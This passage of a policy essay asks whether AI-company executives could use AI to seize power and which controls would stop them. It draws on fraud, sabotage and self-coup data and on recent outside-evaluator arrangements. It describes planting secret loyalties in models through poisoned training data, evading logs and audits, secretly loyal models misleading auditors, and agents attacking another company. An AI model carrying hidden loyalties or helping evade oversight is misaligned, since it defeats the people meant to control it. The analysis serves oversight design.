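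Much of what colleagues noticed about the saboteurs was arguments with coworkers, lateness and poor work, all of which can express a grievance. But technical preparation leaves the same traces whatever the insider's mood.

Most of the common signs in the fraud survey don't involve anger either. Examiners could choose from 20 behaviours, and 84% of the perpetrators had shown at least one. Living beyond one's means was the most common (39%), followed by financial difficulties (29%) and an unusually close association with a supplier or customer (17%). Irritability and bullying were each reported for 11%. Another 12% had been unwilling to share their duties, which could help them hide a fraud. However, many successful executives also guard their responsibilities closely, and the survey didn't include honest staff, so it can't show whether this behaviour is more common among fraudsters.

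In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group could use AI far more capable than today's to seize control of a state. Two of their scenarios show what an executive's preparation might look like. In one, a chief executive demands exclusive access to the newest capabilities, giving security or productivity as the reason. In the other, a chief executive directs AI systems that have replaced her staff to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think that the main way to plant hidden behaviour in a model is to poison its training data. A demand for access leaves a record, and a change to the training data may also leave one if someone logs such changes.

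So the second premise is too strong, but the remaining signs are harder to interpret in an executive. A junior engineer has few innocent reasons to create an unrecorded administrator account. But if a chief executive limits access to a model after a leak, the leak gives her an excellent reason to do so. She can also give the order openly through the usual channels, so it will look like any other decision.

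These warning signs may also be harder to notice in a chief executive. The saboteurs had supervisors who saw them arrive late or quarrel, but a chief executive sets her own hours, and the people she shouts at are her subordinates.

### Powerful people with grievances

An executive can also feel wronged. She may think that the board takes credit for her work or that a co-founder has betrayed her. She may also fear removal, which gives her a reason to act while she still has access. Some of the saboteurs did this, planting destructive code before their employers dismissed them. If the board does remove her, she becomes a former insider, and the older findings about open accounts and shared passwords apply to her.

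South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, shows how a leader can come under this kind of pressure. He declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. He still had all his formal powers, but he also had much to resent and fear. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, lists the short-term triggers as investigations of his wife, conspiracy theories about election fraud, and pressure from an opposition that had won a landslide that year.

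Davidson and colleagues mention other motives that don't require a grievance, namely personal aggrandisement, ideology, and the belief that the alternative to seizing power is a catastrophe. They don't say how many leaders have these motives. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the person starts out wanting much less power. They add that leaders might consider seizing power only when a clear opportunity appears.

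CERT's sabotage model and the critical-path model both describe someone who becomes more hostile over time, which gives colleagues a chance to notice. If the opportunity comes first and the intention follows, there may be no such warning period. An executive could pass every background check and interview honestly, then change her mind when she sees what the newest AI model can do.

The third premise is therefore correct as worded, but some power-seeking executives would have grievances. The middle row of the table may be closer to the truth than the last one, but nobody has the data to determine which is.

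### Two executives who take the same steps

Anna and Beth run similar AI companies. Anna's board humiliated her by removing her as chair, and she wants to make it powerless. Beth has no grievance against anyone, but she is convinced a disaster is coming and that only she can be trusted to prevent it. In the same month, each of them restricts the newest model to a handful of people, has its logs sent to her office, replaces the head of security and asks for a version without safety filters.

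No one could tell Anna from Beth using only the access records and the organisation chart. Listening to them might help a little, since Anna may complain about the board to a friend. Beth will talk about her mission, but so may half of her colleagues, and Anna could do the same because a mission sounds better than revenge. A monitoring programme based on the sabotage studies might identify Anna but would probably miss Beth, who is just as dangerous.

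A third executive, Carol, takes the same four steps because a competitor has tried to steal her company's model. She is harmless, but she looks the same as Anna and Beth in the records. One way to distinguish her is to offer each executive an alternative that serves her stated purpose equally well, such as giving an outside auditor a second copy of the logs. Carol loses little by agreeing, whereas Anna and Beth lose their secrecy. This test doesn't require anyone to judge an executive's mood, but it is imperfect. Carol might refuse out of pride or because she sees the auditor as another possible leak, and Beth might agree and then find another route.

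Motive still matters for prevention. A board might be able to settle Anna's grievance, but Beth has no grievance. Beth may also find it easier to recruit help, because colleagues who would never help Anna take revenge on her board might share Beth's mission and believe they were doing good.

### Fraud by owners and executives

Senior offenders do appear in the fraud examiners' survey. The figures from ACFE by position are as follows.

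| | Employees | Managers | Owners and executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 41% | 41% | 16% |
| Median loss | $50,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |
| Median time before detection | 8 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| Lost their job over the fraud | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| Received no internal punishment | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Owners and executives are a small group, so 16% is a large share. If they made up 2% of the workforce (an invented figure), each would be about nine times as likely as anyone else to appear in the survey. But the survey over-represents large frauds, and executives' frauds tend to be large, so that ratio would overstate how much more dishonest they are.

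Owners and executives accounted for 12% of cases and employees for 58% in the first edition of the survey, in 1996. ACFE describes the change since then as fraudsters moving up the organisation chart. But the early editions covered only the United States, and the first required every certified examiner to submit a case, so part of the change may reflect changes in the survey.

The longer time to detection may be because staff hesitate to question an executive, or because executives commit frauds that are harder to find. Among perpetrators in executive or upper management departments, 20% of cases involved falsified accounts, compared with 6% in the whole survey. The lower rate of dismissal is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the category includes owners, who may have nobody above them who can fire them.

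Among people who falsified accounts, 16% had faced excessive pressure to perform from inside the organisation, compared with 5% of all perpetrators. Cases with such pressure had a median loss of $532,000, the highest for any warning sign, according to ACFE. This suggests that some senior people cheat because they are afraid of missing a target, rather than out of greed or grievance in the usual sense. An executive who has promised investors a breakthrough could be in a similar position.

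Fraud takes money from the employer, though, so an auditor can look for what is missing, and the thief often spends it where colleagues can see. An executive who uses a model to gain influence may take no money and live modestly while the company's profits grow. The survey supports the expectation that seniority delays detection, but it can't provide an estimate of how long a power-seeking executive would go undetected.

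### Leaders who extend their own power

Heads of government who try to keep or enlarge their power are closer to the executive in motive. Political scientists have counted their attempts. John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups called Colpus, define a coup attempt in Asia Times as an attempt to seize executive power that involves a concrete, observable and illegal act by soldiers or civilians. In an ordinary coup, the plotters try to take power from the current or incoming leader. In a self-coup, the leader acts illegally against other parts of the regime, such as the courts or parliament, to stay in office longer or gain more power.

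Yoon's declaration of martial law counts as a self-coup under this definition, but Evo Morales's removal of Bolivia's presidential term limit in 2017 does not, because the courts approved it.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright | Self-coups by democratically elected leaders | 1945 to December 2024 | 46 |
| Goldsmith | Self-coups by national leaders | 1950 to 2022 | 147 |
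| Cline Center | Coups, attempts and conspiracies | 1945 to early 2026 | 1,161 |

Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight international datasets with his own research and found large discrepancies between the existing sources. His total is higher than Chin and Wright's partly because theirs includes only elected leaders. Researchers also disagree about where a self-coup ends and a slower accumulation of power begins. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, found many terms for leaders who expand their own power, in democracies and autocracies, but little agreement on what the terms mean.

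According to Chin and Wright, more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. Holding office apparently helps, but the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a worldwide registry, lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% if conspiracies are excluded and 41% if they are included.

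Chin and Wright's definition requires an observable act, so it excludes a leader who made plans and dropped them when the generals refused. Four-fifths of the 46 attempts is about 37 successes. If another 20 leaders had planned an attempt and then stopped, counting them as failures would lower the success rate to 56%. Leaders also choose when to act, and presumably most try only when they expect to win.

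These data are better than court cases in one respect, because a president who closes parliament and stays in power is easy to count, while a thief who is never discovered is missing from CERT's corpus. But counts of self-coups leave out many takeovers that proceed by incremental and quasi-legal steps. Goldsmith distinguishes these from self-coups, which are rapid, although the two overlap. The slower takeovers are probably the better comparison for an executive who never exceeds her formal authority.

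The datasets also contain some indirect evidence about motive. In democracies, around 40% of self-coup attempts explicitly aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Many of those leaders must have expected to lose power, which is roughly equivalent to an employee being dismissed. But the figures describe only what leaders did, so we can't tell from them how many felt wronged.

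Most failures occurred when military or party elites deserted the leader. Yoon had apparently not secured the support of his own party's leaders, which Chin and Wright call very unusual. All 190 legislators present voted to end martial law, including 18 of the 108 from his party.

The success rates for heads of government can't be applied to a company executive, because some differences between the two make her success less likely, others make it more likely, and there is no sound way to combine them. She commands no army or police force, she is subject to courts she doesn't control, and her board or shareholders may be able to remove her within hours. But she doesn't have to do anything as conspicuous as sending troops into a parliament, and AI might let her manage with fewer people who could desert her.

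### Which findings carry over

The argument's conclusion holds, although its premises need correcting. An executive's lack of anger is little evidence that she is harmless. Seeing no signs of preparation is better evidence, but only if someone independent of her could have noticed them. Some of the findings on motive and warning signs apply to executives more than others do.

| Finding from the case research | Does it carry over to executives? |
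|---|---|
| Insiders act from several motives, and some show no anger | Fully. Money, ambition and conviction can move people at any rank. |
| A sign that many harmless people show produces mostly false alarms | Fully. The arithmetic is the same if plotters are rare. |
| A setback often comes shortly before the act | Partly. A threat of removal could play this role, but an opportunity alone may be enough. |
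| Insiders prepare by widening their access or recruiting colleagues | Partly. An executive may need the same steps, but she can order them openly and give a good reason. |
| Thieves may feel that the work belongs to them | Partly. A founder could easily feel this about a model, but the evidence is weak even for thieves. |
| 85% of saboteurs have a grievance and 80% worry someone beforehand | Not at all, as percentages. They describe known saboteurs, most of them technical staff. |
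| Lateness, poor work and disciplinary records are warning signs | Not at all for a chief executive, who has no supervisor to record them. |

Historians know who led each country and when, so researchers could test the finding about setbacks with existing data. For each self-coup, they could record whether the leader had faced an investigation, an election defeat or a threat of impeachment in the year before. Comparing these leaders with those who never attempted a self-coup would show how much a threat of removal raises the risk. Research on saboteurs has always lacked such a comparison group. The result would apply to presidents, and company executives would still need a separate study.

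## Would the controls that caught staff stop executives using AI?

A company can learn little about an executive's plans from her mood, so it has to rely on controls to stop her. In the case files, controls worked because someone other than the insider operated them. An employer closed the account, an investigator read the logs, or a manager took a complaint seriously. A chief executive may be the boss of all these people, and she could use AI for work that earlier insiders needed colleagues to do.

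### What an executive could do with AI

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize a state. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. They could give AI systems secret loyalties. They could also keep the most powerful capabilities, such as hacking and strategic planning, to themselves. Each makes the others easier. For example, obedient AI workers could build the secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, so they are describing a possible future, not what a chief executive could do today.

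In one of their scenarios, a company with no plan to misuse AI trains a system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out an order that is unethical but legal, which could include making the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive. Until that order, the managers and engineers have behaved normally, so controls have no earlier offence to catch.

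Banerjee and Aarne rate model tampering by insiders as "moderately likely" and by states as more likely. The insider rating is a judgement that isn't based on a count of cases, and it covers everyone from junior engineers upwards. They single out executives because senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents.

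They also point out that junior researchers work directly on training data and weights and attract less attention than an executive would. A chief executive who suddenly started editing training data would be conspicuous, so she would probably want someone else, or an AI system, to do it for her.

### The controls, one at a time

Closing an insider's access works if someone has the authority to do it and knows every way in. Employers clearly had the authority to lock out a dismissed administrator, but they failed because they forgot accounts and passwords. The authority to lock out a chief executive belongs to the board, or to shareholders who can replace the board. But the board may get most of its information from her, and the engineers who would have to lock her out work for her. Dismissing her would also come too late if a model already had a secret loyalty to her, as it did with the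 logic bomb at the defence manufacturer, which was in place before the insider was dismissed.

Logs are useful if the insider cannot rewrite them and somebody reads them. The FBI's system could show what Hanssen had searched for, but nobody checked. Davidson and colleagues expect that an executive could demand unmonitored access to the strongest models, so she may not need to alter a log. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, which would stop her from erasing records of what she had done but not from ordering engineers to turn logging off. An outsider who held a copy of the records would see the gap.

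Tips exposed more frauds than any other method in ACFE's latest survey, and employees sent just over half of those tips. For an inside tip to work, a colleague has to notice something and the recipient has to be willing to act on it. In the currency trader's case, the auditors' concerns got no further than his supervisor. When the suspect is the chief executive, every internal report may end up with her. The tip then has to go to an independent director, a regulator or a journalist.

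Separation of duties works as long as the people who approve each step judge it independently. Two vice-presidents whose pay depends on the chief executive may approve whatever she wants without any criminal intent. Automation could make this worse. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it, the approval isn't an independent check, because a fault in one copy is probably in the other too. Davidson and colleagues want different human teams to control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. Banerjee and Aarne warn, however, that compartmentalising work on data filters reduces productivity and concentrates power among the few who know the whole process.

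An auditor needs access to the right records, someone senior to the suspect to report to, and evidence to find. Stolen money leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but a model with a hidden loyalty may pass every ordinary test. Banerjee and Aarne think that auditors who see only a model's answers are unlikely to discover a hidden loyalty, and that examining the weights works better, though not reliably. In one experiment they cite, an AI judge given a full description of how the training data was poisoned still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

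Changes to a finished model are easier to detect. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights after training and store it in several places, and any later change to the weights will produce a different fingerprint. This does not work during training, when the weights are constantly changing.

Outsiders often noticed sabotage because websites failed or orders went wrong. Volkswagen's fraud came to light after independent researchers measured its cars' emissions on the road. In both situations outsiders could use the product, but they can't use a model that only a few people inside a company can access. They would have to notice the model's effects, perhaps without knowing that a model had caused them.

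| Control | Why it worked against staff | Does it work against a chief executive? | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing access | A superior could close every route | Only if the board finds out in time and staff obey it | The board or shareholders |
| Logs | The insider could not alter them, and someone read them | Not if she can stop the logging or choose who reads the logs | Someone outside who holds a copy |
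| Colleagues' reports | Someone noticed, and the recipient acted | Partly. Staff may still notice, but internal reports may reach her. | Independent directors or a regulator |
| Separation of duties | Approvers judged independently | Weakly, because the approvers depend on her | Approvers she cannot dismiss |
| Audit | The auditor had access and reported to the suspect's superior | Not if she sets the scope | An auditor who answers to the board or a regulator |
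| Discovery by outsiders | The harm was visible | Rarely for an internal model, more often for a public one | Users, researchers and journalists |

These answers apply to a chief executive. A head of research still has a superior, so the older controls should work much better against him, unless the chief executive is part of the scheme.

### Replacing accomplices

Human helpers can refuse to take part or tell others, and AI might let a leader act without them. This argument depends on four claims, some much stronger than others.

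*Large abuses of power need many people.* Davidson and colleagues note that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after widespread dissatisfaction. Within an AI company, building a hidden loyalty into a prominent model currently takes so much technical work that it would be very hard to do unnoticed. But an executive who used a model for something smaller, such as breaking into one rival's email, might need nobody's help.

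The evidence that the people a leader depends on will restrain her is mixed. South Korea's president failed partly because members of his own party voted against him, but about 50 Marines stole equipment together. According to Davidson, a leader who needs supporters also has to give them a justification they can accept. That limits what she can attempt even if none of them would report her.

*AI can do the helpers' work.* It cannot yet replace a whole company's staff, but an executive would need to replace only the people who would see the incriminating steps. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system, if each were as efficient as a human brain. That estimate covers only computing capacity, so it doesn't show that the copies could do the work.

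The claim that the AI helpers will neither refuse nor report her is the weakest, because it depends on how developers train their models. Davidson and colleagues want models to refuse requests for help with a coup and to alert independent people when someone makes one.

If all four claims hold, secrecy becomes much easier. Suppose each accomplice has an independent 20% chance of reporting the plot. Replacing nine of ten accomplices with AI raises the chance that nobody reports it from 11% to 80%. The company also loses bystanders, such as an engineer outside the plot who would have wondered why one project was using so many chips.

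### How far the replies go

AI helpers could leave a much better record than human ones. Conspirators can talk in private, but a company can store the full text of an executive's instructions to a model. An investigator could then read exactly what the executive asked for, instead of relying on the memory of an accomplice who wants a lighter sentence.

Auditors would struggle to read it all. Davidson and colleagues note that some misuse looks like legal activity, such as lobbying, and becomes apparent only over many sessions. AI could help auditors search for such patterns, but a recent case is discouraging. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than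 human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Better models should reduce this problem, but auditors would still be unwise to rely only on the model they are investigating, since a secretly loyal one could mislead them.

Models may also refuse to help. Unlike an employee, a model has no salary to lose, and a company can test its refusals thousands of times before anyone depends on them. But some companies keep versions without safety filters for research, and staff routinely retrain models, which can weaken their restrictions. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend tightly controlling unfiltered versions or not making them. Even if most systems refuse, that may not prevent a coup. In the interview, Davidson argues that one could succeed if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and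 the other 90% did nothing in the confusion.

A frontier model also needs many people to keep it running, including data-centre technicians, network engineers and the staff who buy chips and power. For the foreseeable future, an executive could not do all this alone. But these people don't usually see what anyone asks the model to do, so a technician who replaces a failed chip could help an executive's scheme without knowing it. Staff could report misuse only if they could see signs of it, such as a large share of the company's computing power going to a project that nobody can identify. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues want companies to share information about who uses AI systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power.

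### Who controls the checks

These replies are convincing only if the executive does not control the safeguards. Otherwise, she could undermine them by restricting who may read the full logs, having the instructions rewritten for a model trained to refuse, or choosing which systems an auditor sees.

In an invented example, a company stores every instruction to its models, trains them to refuse illegal requests and employs an internal audit team. The chief executive controls all three safeguards. She orders the audit team to skip her own project, saying it is commercially sensitive, and asks for a version of the model with fewer refusals, saying the ordinary one keeps rejecting legitimate security work. Both orders sound reasonable. The company still keeps the logs, but nobody independent has permission to open them. If the board's own auditor could open them without asking her, the same two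 orders would be much less effective.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but they give several reasons to build them anyway. The leader cannot remove government oversight on her own, and other powerful people may resist losing information or authority that they already have. A safeguard that barely slows anyone's work is also harder to attack as wasteful. Even a removable safeguard could stop leaders who would act only if they had an easy opportunity.

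The argument about opportunity is plausible, but no data show how many leaders are opportunists. The point about resistance is easier to act on now. If two board members and an outside evaluator receive the access records every month, an executive who stops the reports has to explain why to all three. She may have a good reason, but she can't remove the safeguard unnoticed.

### Outside checks in December 2026

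Some checks were only promises at the end of 2026, while others were law or already at work.

| Check | Status | Main weakness if the suspect is the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Pledged in September 2026 | It is voluntary |
| METR at Anthropic | Operating since October 2026 | Anthropic chose the evaluator |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreements announced in November 2026; not every start date is public | OpenAI limits what they see and whom they meet |
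| Whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 | Enacted and in force | It mainly covers staff who work on safety risks |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is voluntary, and the embarrassment a company may suffer for breaking it is unlikely to deter an executive who is planning something far worse.

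Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out its pledge. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

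Anthropic also encourages its staff to speak to the METR team as they would to colleagues. This could be the most valuable part of the arrangement if the suspect is an executive, because a worried engineer can talk to someone in the building who does not report to that executive. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the permanent examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks, but Anthropic chose METR itself.

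OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their access and the length of their visits differ. Six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo did not say when its work would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

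Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer with a complaint about her chief executive would therefore have good reason not to approach the team. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

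OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this kind of assessment yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the programme might satisfy the White House accord, but argued that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since few employees need the company's approval to talk to a colleague.

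Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out to investigate whether *models* try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. An evaluator with that brief might discover a secret loyalty by accident, but would have no particular reason to ask who can use an unfiltered model or who ordered a change to the logs. Adding those questions to the brief would take little effort, but the answers would still have to reach someone who could act on them. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warned that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

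Illinois's audit law, SB 315, has an advantage over the voluntary arrangements because an executive can't withdraw it. How much it would help against a chief executive depends on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and who receives the report. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person, which addresses the problem of complaints reaching the suspect. But a technician outside the safety teams may not qualify for the protection, and the law can't help if AI has replaced everyone who would have seen the wrongdoing.

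A government can also investigate without the company's consent. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force executives to produce documents and testify under oath, regardless of the company's agreements with its evaluators. But this lawsuit followed an attack that another company had noticed. If an internal model were misused in secret, a prosecutor might have no lead to investigate.
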